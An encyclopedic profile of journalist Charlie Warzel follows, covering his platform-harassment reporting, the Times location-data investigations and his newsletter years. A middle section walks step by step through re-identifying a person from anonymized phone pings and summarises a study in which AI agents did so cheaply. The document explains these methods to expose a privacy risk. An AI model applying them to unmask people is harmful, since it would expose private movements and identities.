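# Charlie Warzel: a career from BuzzFeed News and the New York Times to The Atlantic

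## How did Charlie Warzel come to cover technology, and what did he report at BuzzFeed News?

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who writes about how technology companies and their products affect behaviour, politics and trust. He worked for NBC News in Washington around 2010, then for the trade magazine Adweek, and by 2013 for BuzzFeed News. In March 2019 he joined the opinion section of the New York Times. He left in April 2021 to write an independent newsletter, Galaxy Brain, and took it to The Atlantic that November as a contributing writer. The magazine made him a staff writer a year later, as Chris Roush reported in *The Atlantic hires Warzel to cover tech* (2022). Since November 2025 he has also hosted a podcast called Galaxy Brain.

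Most of his work concerns platforms, which are online services, such as Facebook or Twitter (now X), that host what their users post and decide how widely to show it. The second role matters more, because Facebook picks an audience for each post by ranking it, while a telephone company has no say in who hears a call. Platforms live mostly on advertising and earn more when people stay longer. This is why people speak of an "attention economy", in which media and technology companies compete for scarce human attention. Misinformation is false or misleading information, and disinformation is misinformation spread on purpose. If a ranking system favours whatever holds attention, a false story that holds more of it than a dull true one will spread further, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

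### The number Facebook left out

Warzel began covering technology without having planned to. After college he became a researcher on the television side of NBC News, a job he described to Brad Esposito (2021), in *Maybe the kind of reform that we want*, as being "a glorified production assistant". In 2010 he asked to write a blog covering Washington for younger readers, and NBC turned him down. He got into technology by covering digital media companies for Adweek, where he met people from BuzzFeed. BuzzFeed hired him and assigned him to technology because he already wrote about digital media. BuzzFeed closed its newsroom, BuzzFeed News, in May 2023.

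Warzel's first article on how platforms steer behaviour appeared in 2013. Facebook showed people how many others had liked a post but not how many had seen it. Warzel argued that the second figure would embarrass users, and that few would keep posting after learning that 500 friends had read something and none had responded. Social Media Today quoted his line that the only thing worse than an empty room is "a room full of friends and family and having them ignore you".

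Lars Backstrom, an engineer on Facebook's News Feed (the ranked list of posts each user sees), publicly called the premise "just plain wrong", according to Business Insider's *Facebook Engineer Responds To BuzzFeed's Heavy Criticism That 'No One's Listening'*. He wrote that his colleagues had built and tested a view counter and concluded that people cared far more about who liked their posts than about how many people saw them.

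Warzel and Backstrom both accepted that Facebook had a count of how many people saw a post and chose not to show it. They disagreed only about why. A study of Facebook's logs, which Social Media Today described, found that a typical post reached 35 percent of the author's friends. Someone with 300 friends was therefore reaching about a hundred of them, presumably many more than pressed "like". Backstrom had a test to support his explanation of Facebook's motive, though he also had an employer to defend, while Warzel was reasoning from incentives.

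Warzel ended up talking to the head engineer of News Feed about how the company decided what to prioritize, and came away from the affair thinking that platforms "aren't neutral". That conclusion does not depend on the motive. If anything, Backstrom's rebuttal supports it, because a company that tests which numbers people respond to, and then displays those, is shaping what its users do.

Warzel next asked how this engineering affected people, and he noticed how constantly users harassed women and people of colour. He became, by his own account, "obsessed" with the platforms' rules, which forbade much of this abuse but which he thought the companies never enforced. So he and other reporters would find a post that broke the published rules, take it to the company, and ask what was going on.

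He told Esposito that "almost a direct line" ran from this harassment to Gamergate, the 2014 campaign of abuse against women who made or wrote about video games. From there he traced it to the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that grew up online, then to the message board 4chan and its Trump memes in 2015, and on to the pro-Trump media. This is a convincing account of how one story led him to the next, but it is thin as a claim about causes. Some people and habits recur along the line, but Warzel offered no way to separate what the platforms did from what their users would have done anyway. When Esposito asked him about this, he said nobody would ever fully untangle it.

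### Twitter and harassment

BuzzFeed News published his longest treatment of the subject, *A Honeypot for Assholes*, on 11 August 2016. The article describes Twitter's ten-year failure to stop harassment and takes its title from a former employee's phrase. Warzel drew on interviews with ten high-level former employees, most of whom he did not name. He began with Ariel Waldman, a blogger who had unsuccessfully asked Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, for help against a stalker in 2008.

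Little had changed in eight years, partly because several of Twitter's early leaders had come from Blogger, Google's publishing tool, believing that a service should not judge what people publish. Executives took to calling Twitter "the free speech wing of the free speech party". Twitter's design also played a part, since any stranger could reply to anyone and the target could not remove the reply. Staff had suggested putting replies from people the tweet's author followed at the top, but one former employee said the company had not built this in five years. The company also put growth and revenue first around its 2013 stock-market listing, and it went through seven heads of product from 2010.

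Leslie Miley, a former Twitter engineering manager, complained that the company looked for abuse the way it looked for spam, by searching for keywords, even though whether a tweet is abusive depends on who sends it to whom. He had argued internally that a filter for one common insult would also catch British users who meant the word fondly.

When videos of beheadings by Islamic State spread on Twitter, Dick Costolo, then the chief executive, wanted them removed, but colleagues who feared censorship won an exception for newsworthy material. Warzel said in a *Fresh Air* interview (KCUR, 2016) that the company was still struggling to balance free speech with removing such content.

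Warzel's sources told him that in May 2015 Costolo secretly ordered staff to filter abusive tweets out of a question-and-answer session with President Obama. Staff fed an algorithm thousands of examples of abuse and also removed tweets by hand, protection that ordinary users did not get. Two sources said the company hid the decision from senior employees who might object.

Twitter complained of "inaccuracies in the details and unfair portrayals" but declined to dispute specific points, according to SiliconANGLE's *Killing one bird with two stones* (2016). Fortune (2016) described a "communication breakdown" between BuzzFeed and both Twitter and Costolo. BuzzFeed's managing editor, John Paczkowski, said his newsroom had contacted Twitter before publication.

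Other evidence supports the general picture. Costolo had written "We suck at dealing with abuse" in a 2015 staff email, which PBS reported after it leaked. Fortune (2017) quoted him conceding that he "maybe didn't act as forcefully or aggressively" on abuse as a founder would have. Amnesty International's *Toxic Twitter* (2018) concluded that the company appeared to enforce its rules inadequately when women reported abuse. None of this evidence concerns the claim about the Obama filter, which still rests on unnamed sources.

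### What 2,702 volunteers can show

A week after the investigation, Warzel asked readers in *Take Our Twitter Harassment Survey* what had happened when they reported abuse. BuzzFeed News published the results in September 2016 under a headline stating that Twitter had done nothing for 90 percent of respondents.

The survey drew 2,702 people, of whom 1,478 (55 percent) said they had been targets. A smaller group, 2,115 people, answered the question about their most recent report:

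- 46 percent knew of no action by Twitter.
- 29 percent never heard back.
- 18 percent received a ruling that the tweet broke no rule.
- 56 people (2.6 percent) said Twitter deleted the offending account, and 22 (1 percent) said it issued a warning.

The headline needs careful reading, even setting aside who these people were, because its 90 percent includes reports that Twitter answered and rejected. Without those, the figure is 75 percent. The rejections may well have been wrong, but Twitter did respond. Warzel also acknowledged that Twitter sometimes acted without telling the person who had complained. The numbers contain at least one clear error, since the results article puts the share of targets who reported their abuse at a third, while the longer companion piece, BuzzFeed News' *It Only Adds To The Humiliation*, puts it at two-thirds.

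The sample is the bigger problem. BuzzFeed recruited largely on Twitter and said in the invitation that the service had "virtually been optimized" for abuse, so people with a grievance had the most reason to reply. Warzel rightly warned that his respondents were probably not typical of Twitter's users. The percentages describe only the volunteers and can't be used to estimate how common abuse was on Twitter, or what share of all reports the company ignored. Estimating how common harassment is requires something like the sample behind *Online Harassment 2016*, a nationally representative telephone survey of 3,002 Americans aged 15 and over. It found that 47 percent of internet users had experienced harassment or abuse somewhere online.

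The respondents were volunteers, so their answers could show that something happened but not how often, and the individual cases were more informative than the percentages. Kelly Ellis, a software engineer, reported a user who had sent her a barrage of 70 tweets, including one that wished for her to be raped. Twitter told her that he had broken no rule, then banned him two hours after BuzzFeed News published her story. Warzel's BuzzFeed News article *Twitter Is Still Dismissing Harassment Reports And Frustrating Victims* gave further examples of tweets that came down only after press coverage. Twitter's head of communications, Kristin Binns, objected that nobody could verify anonymous answers. Her objection was fair, but Twitter had the complete figures and she offered none.

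### The Facebook memo

On 29 March 2018, *Growth at Any Cost* (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, 2018) published an internal post titled "The Ugly", which Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth had written on 18 June 2016. Bosworth argued that Facebook believed in connecting people so deeply that anything which connected more of them was good by definition. He granted that someone might die after being exposed to bullies, or "in a terrorist attack coordinated on our tools". He wrote that all the company's growth work was justified anyway, including its "questionable contact importing practices" and whatever it would one day have to do in China.

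The post became public while Facebook was already in trouble because outsiders had improperly collected its users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, replied that he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it. Bosworth said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, and had wanted to start a debate. One former employee remembered it as among Bosworth's least popular posts, while another called it "super popular internally".

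Nobody disputed the memo's text, so this story was better supported than the Twitter investigation. But Mac and colleagues presented the memo as evidence of what Facebook's leadership understood, and it is direct evidence only about one leader. They found no record of how Zuckerberg responded in 2016, though Bosworth was running the company's consumer hardware a year later. They also exaggerated when they wrote that the worst of the memo soon came true. One of their two examples was the murder of an Israeli teenager by a man who had boasted on Facebook that he planned to die a martyr, but boasting on a platform is not the same as coordinating an attack there. The other was a lawsuit against Facebook by the parents of five people whom Hamas had allegedly killed since June 2014, two years before Bosworth wrote his post.

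The story was one of three in a BuzzFeed News series on Facebook that won a 2019 Mirror Award, which Syracuse University's Newhouse School gives for reporting on the media industry. *Finalists Announced in 2019 Mirror Awards Competition* (Loughlin, 2019) credits Warzel as a co-writer of only the memo story. Pranav Dixit and Ryan Mac wrote *How WhatsApp Destroyed a Village*, and Megha Rajagopalan and Aisha Nazim wrote *We Had to Stop Facebook*, on anti-Muslim violence. The Newhouse School's *Past Winners* lists Miles O'Brien and Cameron Hickey in the same entry, so BuzzFeed apparently shared the prize with O'Brien's PBS NewsHour series on junk news.

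### Ovadya's "information apocalypse"

Warzel's most speculative major BuzzFeed article had appeared that February. *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018) profiled Aviv Ovadya, an MIT-trained engineer then at the University of Michigan. Weeks before the 2016 election, Ovadya had given Bay Area technologists a talk called "Infocalypse" on how platforms rewarded misleading and polarizing material. The platform employees who heard it largely ignored him. He now warned that free AI software would let anyone fake anything convincingly, without the skill and time that forgery had always required. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington could already make videos of politicians appearing to say things they had never said, and hobbyists were pasting celebrities' faces into pornography.

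Ovadya called one of the harms he expected "diplomacy manipulation," meaning the use of a fake recording, such as one of a leader declaring war, that was convincing enough to provoke a rash response. Fake recordings of leaders have since appeared, including a March 2022 video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, and Zelensky rebutted it the same day. As of 2026, there is no public record of a fake provoking the retaliation Ovadya feared.

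"Polity simulation" meant bots posing as citizens and flooding officials with believable pleas. Warzel pointed to a cruder precedent from 2017, when more than a million fake accounts swamped a US consultation on net neutrality. The AI version was feasible by 2019, when Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted about a thousand machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Medicaid as an experiment.

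The forecast that most nearly came true was "automated laser phishing", in which software studies public information about a person and then imitates someone they trust. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were fake.

Ovadya's prediction of "reality apathy" is harder to judge. Ovadya thought that people swamped by fakes would stop trying to tell what was true and give up on the news, and asked in *What's Worse Than Fake News?* which would hurt more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". In the Reuters Institute's international surveys, the share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news did rise, from 29 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2024. But people avoid the news for many reasons, including that it depresses them, and the figures do not show that fakes caused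 the increase.

Ovadya described a black market in "human puppets", manipulable people used instead of bots, though he himself called the idea far-fetched. The closest known case is probably from September 2024, when US prosecutors accused two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT of covertly funding a Tennessee company that paid American commentators. Several of the commentators said they had been deceived, but the case involved a single state operation and not a market in such people.

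Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, made the shrewdest prediction in the article. She told Warzel that nobody needs to make a fake, because once people know fakes exist, a public figure can dismiss a genuine recording as one. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was generated by AI.

The article's catalogue of techniques has aged well, but its forecast of an apocalypse has held up less well. Warzel admitted that such forecasts relied more on judgement than on measurement, but every expert he quoted shared the alarm. Justin Hendrix of the NYC Media Lab told him that "a couple of big hoaxes" would be enough to convince the public that nothing was real. Nobody in the article asked why people who had learned to distrust one video would stop believing everything else.

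## What did he do at the New York Times, and what did the Privacy Project find?

The opinion section of the New York Times created the post of "Opinion writer at large" for Warzel when it hired him in March 2019. According to the editors' memo, which Talking Biz News published, he was to write a regular newsletter on technology, media and politics, analyse breaking news, and carry out longer investigations. He stayed in Missoula, Montana, where he had moved from New York in 2017. Opinion writers at the Times work separately from the newsroom and may argue for a cause, and he later got his biggest story because of that freedom.

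### The Privacy Project

The Times launched the Privacy Project, a series on data collection and surveillance, on 10 April 2019, with Warzel as its lead writer. The series covered online tracking, genetics and facial recognition, and its editors planned to move from explanation to debate and then to calls for action. It won the Online News Association's 2019 award for online commentary. The series published 67 pieces in its first 63 days, according to the association's Online Journalism Awards page, *The Privacy Project*. The writers included academics, lawyers, a comedian and a priest. Times staff also built a cheap facial-recognition machine around a public camera in Bryant Park, Manhattan, and used it on the public.

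In July the op-ed editor listed the lessons from the project so far. GCDI's *What We've Learned From Our Privacy Project* reproduced the list, which began with how easily anyone could get surveillance tools and how little people knew about what happened to their data.

The Times was also part of this trade. *New York Times series The Privacy Project* (Dissent, 2019) reported that the day after the launch, the bookmarking service Pinboard complained on Twitter that the project's homepage was "stuffed to the gills with third-party tracking scripts". The editors had promised to examine the Times's own dealings in data, but the Times sells advertising, so it had an obvious interest in how far that examination went.

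### Fifty billion pings

"One Nation, Tracked", the project's main investigation, came out in seven parts, starting on 19 December 2019. Warzel wrote it with Stuart A. Thompson, who ran the opinion section's visual journalism team. They worked from a leaked file of location pings, each recording where a phone was at a given moment. Phones usually send pings through apps. Most people know that a map app uses their location, but fewer know that its developer may sell the data to companies that resell it.

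The file contained more than 50 billion pings from more than 12 million American phones over several months in 2016 and 2017, according to IAPP's *Smartphone tracking investigation results in sense of alarm*. That is about 4,000 pings per phone. The file came from people inside a location-data company that the Times did not name, and it covered Washington, New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Gizmodo's *Holy Shit, Reportedly*.

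Warzel said in an interview, republished by GIJN as *How The New York Times is Visualizing the Smartphone Tracking Industry*, that the sources chose the opinion section because they wanted someone to argue for change. He described the work as the reverse of normal reporting, because the two reporters already had the information and were asking people to come and look at it. Many of the people they emailed suspected a scam, so they went to Pasadena, California, and knocked on doors.

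They traced phones to a Supreme Court technology worker, a House committee director, a senator's national security adviser and two Secret Service agents, among others, according to Gizmodo's *‘Anonymized’ Location Data Leak Allows Reporters to Quickly Track Trump’s Secret Service*. The CIA bans phones inside its headquarters, but the file showed phones in its car parks and then on the way to their owners' homes. Someone who entered the Pentagon on working days also visited a mental health and substance abuse clinic several times.

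*You Are Being Tracked* (2019) describes a less dramatic case that better shows why ordinary people might care. A Microsoft engineer visited Amazon's campus and later took a job there. Anyone at Microsoft with the file could have guessed that he was thinking of leaving.

Thompson identified about 80 companies connected with the trade. Some denied dealing in location data and said they tracked something like a customer's "journey path", which Warzel considered the same thing. Foursquare's chief executive told Thompson that the company received locations from a list of apps, but kept them only briefly and did not use them. Cuebiq, another location company, told Gizmodo that it had "strong privacy controls" and complied with the law, but federal law put almost no limits on the trade.

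The Deadline Club (2020), a New York journalists' association, gave its 2020 opinion-writing prize to Thompson, Warzel and their colleague Alex Kingsbury for the series. Thompson and Warzel were also finalists in the national reporting category of the Livingston Awards, which honor journalists under 35, according to Wallace House's *Announcing the 2020 Livingston Award Finalists* (2020).

### From a phone to a name

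The industry's main defence was that its data contained no names. This is a weak defence, because a phone's movements usually reveal a home, and a home often leads to a name. Suppose that a file lists a phone only as "device 7F3A", with three weeks of pings:

1. Divide the map into squares about ten metres across and count the phone's pings in each. Two squares have far more than the rest.
2. Sort the pings by time. The phone is in the first square on most nights, so its owner probably lives there. It is in the second on weekday afternoons, so the owner probably works there.
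3. Look up the address in the first square. It is a single-family house, and the public property deed names a married couple.
4. Look up the second address. It is a dental practice, and its website lists one of the couple as a dentist.
5. Device 7F3A now has a name, and so does every other ping in its record, including any at a clinic, a church or a motel.

Thompson and Warzel tracked President Trump in much the same way. They isolated phones at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, and noticed one that went on to his golf courses. Its stops matched his schedule on a day when he played golf with Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, according to Kristian's *The New York Times tracked Trump's movements*. They concluded that the phone belonged to a Secret Service agent. They followed it to the agent's house and found a name in public deeds, according to Techdirt's *Using Trump As A Prop, The Myth Of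 'Anonymized' Cell Data*. They could then identify the agent's spouse and see what looked like the school run, Warzel said in PBS NewsHour's *Why we should take digital privacy and governance more seriously*. The tracking took "only minutes", according to *How to Track President Trump* (Thompson and Warzel, 2019).

The method works because hardly anyone shares another person's whole routine. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Critics replied that more people would share the same points in a larger population, and one of them estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of some 20 million people.

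Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested that reply on the records of a million people. They drew increasingly large random samples and found that the share of unique records fell slowly. With four points, 98 percent of records were still unique at one million people, and they estimated with a model that 93 percent would be at 60 million. They also proved that the decline slows as a dataset grows, so extending the last measured slope in a straight line gives a minimum. For 60 million people, that minimum is 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five.

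A location record can be unique without revealing whose it is. Someone who already knows four places a colleague has been can find that colleague's record, but a stranger has to start from the home and workplace, and their success depends on how precise the locations are. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* cites an analysis of US Census data by Philippe Golle and Kurt Partridge, in which home and workplace together identified only 5 percent of people. That figure was based on census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 residents. When Golle and Partridge used census blocks, which are often the size of a city block, the typical worker's combination of home and workplace was unique. Location pings from an app can be even more precise than census blocks.

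Searching for names used to be the slow part of identifying people from location data. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave this work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to search the web and decide what to look up next. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of location pings around each person's real home and any workplace. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per attempt. The researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources, partly because about half lived in buildings with several households. The sample was small and the pings were artificial, but at that price a thousand attempts would cost about $2,240, whereas the two reporters in 2019 had to choose whom to trace.

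### The phones at the Capitol

In February 2021 Thompson and Warzel wrote about a second leaked file, from 6 January, the day Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. FlowingData's *Tracking Capitol rioters through their mobile phone data* (2021) reported that the file contained about 100,000 location pings from thousands of phones, around 130 of which were inside the Capitol during the attack. About 40 percent of the phones near the rally stage during the speeches were later in or around the Capitol, according to Political Wire's *Apps Tracked the Capitol Rioters* (2021).

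Unlike the 2019 file, this one included each phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. Other companies sell lists that pair these identifiers with names and addresses, so anyone with both the file and such a list can identify phone owners without working out where they live and work. The Times matched about 2,000 phones to personal details this way within seconds, according to Stuff (2021). In April 2021, Apple began to make iPhone apps ask permission before reading the identifier. This made matching harder, but anyone with the location data could still work out where a phone was overnight.

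Warzel overstated the evidence when he told Nieman Reports that the story's animation showed "beyond a shadow of a doubt" a link between Trump's words and the attack. The pings show that people went from the rally to the Capitol but not why, and some had made plans to march before Trump spoke. The 40 percent figure also covers only phones whose apps supplied data to this file, and nobody knows how well those phones represented the crowd.

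The source wanted the rioters brought to justice but also objected to anyone collecting such data. Warzel said he had talked to 50 people the reporters found in the file, and that the Times named only the one who agreed. OneZero's *Note to Reporters* argued that the reporters should not have used the data at all. In its view, the story made tracking look useful just as New York legislators were considering a ban on police purchases of location data, and failed to mention that police would mostly aim such tools at Black people and other minorities.

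This objection is stronger against the Capitol story than against the 2019 series. In 2019 few readers had seen how little anonymity protected people, and a demonstration was more convincing than another warning. By 2021 the same reporters had already shown this, and they could have explained the advertising identifier without a map of rioters.

### What lawmakers and regulators did

Prosecutors got their own location data from Google with a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to list the phones in a given area at a given time. A judge refused to exclude the results from one defendant's case, according to Lawfare's *U.S. Federal Judge Denies Motion to Suppress Jan. 6 Location Data*. Agencies that buy data from brokers have often done so without a warrant. The Secret Service, whose own agent had unwittingly led the reporters to Trump, used a tool called Locate X that draws on data from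 ordinary apps. According to 404 Media's *'FYI. A Warrant Isn’t Needed'*, the agency believed it needed no warrant because users had accepted the apps' terms of service.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did pass a law that month barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, including precise locations, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. That law addresses the national security risks the series described but does not restrict the domestic trade. The United States still has no general federal privacy law.

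The Federal Trade Commission did more, using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. It sued the data broker Kochava in 2022. In January 2024 it barred another broker, X-Mode, from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, the first order of its kind. Orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla followed that December. But each order binds only one company, and the broadest rules have come from the states. Maryland's privacy law, in effect since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise locations. Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026.

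The incentive to collect location data remains. A special report by the press-freedom group CPJ quotes an August 2026 finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation that sharing this data can raise the price of an app's advertising space. The report also cites the 2019 series, in which Thompson and Warzel easily traced a Washington Post journalist, to warn reporters that meeting a source in person may not be safe.

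### Attention and election denial

Warzel's other main subject at the Times was misinformation, which he increasingly explained in terms of attention. In February 2021 he published an interview with Michael Goldhaber, a former physicist who had written about the attention economy in *Wired* in 1997. Goldhaber meant "economy" literally, because people have a fixed amount of attention each day and cannot make more. Warzel told Nieman Reports that whatever attention he gave his phone in the morning, he could not give to the dogs whining to go out. People who gather a lot of attention gain something close to power. Warzel thought this explained Trump, whose statements were so outrageous that even his opponents had to discuss them. He also concluded that many disputes about free speech on platforms were really about amplification, or who gets access to a large audience.

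The theory poorly predicted what would happen when Trump lost his Twitter account. Warzel called him "truly neutered" without it, but Trump kept his hold on the Republican Party while posting mainly on Truth Social, his own much smaller platform, and won the presidency again in 2024.

Thompson and Warzel also looked for the influence of attention on individual people. For *They Used to Post Selfies*, published in January 2021, they read the public Facebook histories of dozens of people active in groups that denied Joe Biden's election victory. Warzel told Esposito about a pattern in which people tried all kinds of posts and got almost no response, until one day they called Covid a hoax and got a lot of reactions.

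The mechanism is plausible, but the reporters had picked people who were already election deniers. They did not follow anyone who posted a false claim, got the same burst of attention and then went back to posting family photographs, so the histories cannot show how often attention changes people. The posts also do not show whether someone believes a claim or has only learned that it gets a response.

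Warzel's own coverage could also give false claims attention. He worried about this most with QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump was secretly fighting a ring of child abusers and would have its members executed. Technology reporters had noticed it early, on fringe message boards, and Warzel thought that political reporters who came to it later took it either too seriously or not seriously enough. He also feared that attacks by leading Democrats would draw people to QAnon simply because they disliked Democrats.

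He traced this worry to *The Oxygen of Amplification*, a 2018 report by Whitney Phillips, a communication scholar. It made him reconsider his years of critical reporting on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, which had also raised Jones's profile. He proposed covering such people according to their power. In early 2021, that meant treating Marjorie Taylor Greene, a new Republican congresswoman who had promoted QAnon, as an unserious lawmaker. An advantage of this approach is that it allows coverage to change as a person gains power, as Greene did when Republicans won the House in 2022 and she became an ally of the new Speaker.

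### Do platforms change what people believe?

Joseph Bernstein, a reporter at BuzzFeed News, made a well-known case against journalism of this kind in "Bad News", an essay in the September 2021 issue of *Harper's*. He argued that Facebook's critics had accepted the company's claim to advertisers that it can influence what people do, and had repeated it as an accusation, although the evidence that online advertising persuades people is weak. He added that researchers had never defined disinformation well, and that established media and universities benefited from a theory that presented them as the solution.

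Later experiments partly supported him. For three months around the 2020 election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, altered the feeds of thousands of consenting users. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some people posts chronologically instead of ranking them, and removed reshared posts from other people's feeds. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. The results, published in 2023, showed that the changes clearly affected what people saw but had no measurable effect on political polarization.

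Three months is a short time to change attitudes that formed over years, and Meta was also running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. By contrast, in a 2025 report on an experiment on X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that people who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party for ten days felt slightly warmer towards it.

Warzel's own position was milder than the one Bernstein attacked. He told Esposito in March 2021, shortly before he left the Times, that some of what happened online was ordinary human behaviour, but that platforms gave people access to an amount of attention that had been "basically unfathomable" 15 years earlier. The Meta experiments didn't test this claim, because they measured the effects of reading rather than the rewards for posting. A few frequent posters could learn to make increasingly wild claims even if most users were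 unmoved by their feeds.

The closest evidence on that point supports Warzel. William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and reported in 2021 that those who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. They found the same effect in experiments where they controlled the rewards. They did not test whether the same rewards lead people to post or believe false claims.

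## Why did he leave for a newsletter, what does Out of Office argue, and how did he reach The Atlantic?

On 11 April 2021, New York Times media columnist Ben Smith reported that Warzel was leaving for Substack, a service that lets writers email newsletters to readers and charge for them. The Times would not comment, according to Slashdot. The paper had recently told its staff not to start newsletters. When Esposito raised this two weeks before Smith's report, Warzel declined to discuss it "for my own safety".

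In his launch post, *Welcome to Galaxy Brain*, Warzel said he was bothered by his relationship with his readers. Some people assumed he had quarrelled with the Times, but he called himself an admirer of the paper. BuzzFeed and the Times were both "big, polarizing brands", and many people who opened his stories wanted only a headline to use in a political argument. He was also tired of tying every idea to that week's news. He had run a newsletter for each employer and enjoyed the contact with readers, but had given up both newsletters. He wanted one he could keep, where he could think aloud about a subject for months without having to reach a verdict. He named it after an internet joke about people whose grand theories are wrong.

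He also told Esposito that journalists were learning to measure their own value, which was uncomfortable because in most workplaces some people's work subsidizes other people's. But he thought a large following owed a lot to luck. The early bloggers had started at the right moment, taken their readers to Twitter, and used their followings there to get good jobs, after which they could afford to go independent. Warzel came too late for blogging but joined Twitter early. He cited the venture capitalist Li Jin's argument that the internet had no middle class of creators.

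Substack keeps a tenth of what subscribers pay. At the time it offered some writers "Pro" deals, a lump sum for the first year in return for most of that year's subscription money. Warzel had no such deal, so his income depended on readers from the start, though he accepted help with his health insurance and money to pay freelance editors and fact-checkers. Everyone on his list got a weekly column, and paying subscribers got at least three newsletters a week.

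Paying subscribers also got access to Sidechannel, a set of chat rooms on Discord, a chat service built for video game players. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had the idea, and eight newsletter writers launched it together. A paid subscription to any one of their newsletters gave access to all the rooms. In *Lets Get Weird On Sidechannel!*, Warzel complained that people on Twitter competed for likes and that their remarks often reached a hostile audience. He hoped that a smaller, paying group would argue in better faith and let readers see how reporters changed their minds.

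Sidechannel opened on 19 April with a live chat between Newton and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Writer collectives gain steam amid a strengthening creator economy* (2021). Thousands of people joined in the first week. Sidechannel continued after Warzel left Substack, and Platformer still offers it to paying members in 2026.

### What 1,400 subscribers were worth

The day after the launch, the political scientist Ian Bremmer predicted that Warzel would be making a million dollars a year within twelve months. Ten days in, Warzel had several hundred paying subscribers. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist with a large Substack following, mocked the slow start on Twitter. Warzel, who had left the Times to get away from winning readers through outrage, answered in *The Failing Galaxy Brain* that outrage was good for business but he wanted no part of it. He also reported that Greenwald's tweet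 had brought him a few thousand dollars in subscriptions in about an hour, from people who wanted to spite Greenwald.

Nieman Lab's *The Atlantic jumps on the paid newsletter bandwagon with nine new emails* (2021) quotes his farewell post from that November, in which he reported more than 16,000 subscribers, just over 1,400 of them paying. His revenue had just reached an annual rate of $100,000. At $6 a month, 1,400 subscriptions would bring in $100,800 a year, or less than $90,000 after Substack's cut and card fees. He never had a full year at that rate, and he made "considerably less" than he had at the Times.

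About 3 percent of subscribers were cancelling. If that was a monthly rate, as such figures usually are, Warzel needed about 40 new subscribers a month to stay at 1,400. Many of his new paying readers came after people shared his work on Twitter, and he thought he had reached the limit of what he could get there. The newsletter was supposed to free him from chasing attention on platforms, but it still depended on Twitter to bring in customers.

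He also thought his subject was too broad. The most profitable newsletters covered one narrow field, often one where readers could charge the subscription to their employer. Many of the people who opened his emails most often didn't pay for them, and a small minority of paying subscribers expected him to write what they wanted.

Money was only part of the trouble, because he also disliked working alone. Years later he told the podcast host Peter Kafka that he might have stayed if he had found a partner, according to StationLM's *The Internet’s Let-It-Rip Era, With The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel* (2026). But a partnership made little financial sense, because a good partner would write about similar things and so would already share many of his readers. If two writers had 1,400 subscribers each and 400 people paid for both, a joint newsletter at the same price would have 2,400 subscribers, and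 each writer would earn the equivalent of 1,200 subscriptions, down from 1,400.

Warzel acknowledged that he might be giving up too early and that, with a few more years of patience, he could have earned more than any publication would pay him. His farewell post also suggested that independent newsletters paid best for writers who had no place elsewhere, including some who had alienated every employer. In *What am I doing here?*, Emily Writes agreed that such writers existed but thought the remark showed "some privilege". She was a New Zealand columnist who had given up on a journalism career years before. Her newsletter gave her a full-time income from writing for the first time, and several months with almost no abuse. Warzel had a magazine job waiting for him, so his seven months on Substack are a poor guide to what it was worth to writers without one.

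### Nine newsletters under one paywall

The Atlantic announced on 2 November 2021 that Warzel and eight other writers would produce newsletters for its subscribers. The others included the political commentator David French, the novelist Xochitl Gonzalez and Tom Nichols, who wrote about international affairs. Warzel explained, in a remark quoted by Poynter, that he was "worth more to a publication as part of a package". He rarely broke news, and he thought analysis was hard to sell by itself. In April, one of his former Times readers had commented under his Sidechannel post that she could not afford to keep adding subscriptions. Galaxy Brain cost about $72 a year at the monthly price, while The Atlantic online cost $50.

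The newsletter was free to read in November, and after that only the magazine's subscribers could read it. Everyone on Warzel's list, paying or not, got a free year of the magazine from December. He had to refund people who had paid for a year in advance, which he expected to cost him tens of thousands of dollars.

Warzel promised readers "the same amount of editorial freedom", in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *Galaxy Brain is Moving to The Atlantic*. But the magazine had editorial control over the newsletters, according to Axios' *The Atlantic adds 9 writers to new newsletter platform* (2021). When Nieman Lab asked whether the writers would be as free as before, the executive editor, Adrienne LaFrance, replied only that the magazine encouraged all its writers to pursue their "preoccupations and curiosities". Both descriptions may have been accurate, since an editor can have the final say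 and seldom use it, but Warzel could no longer guarantee that freedom himself.

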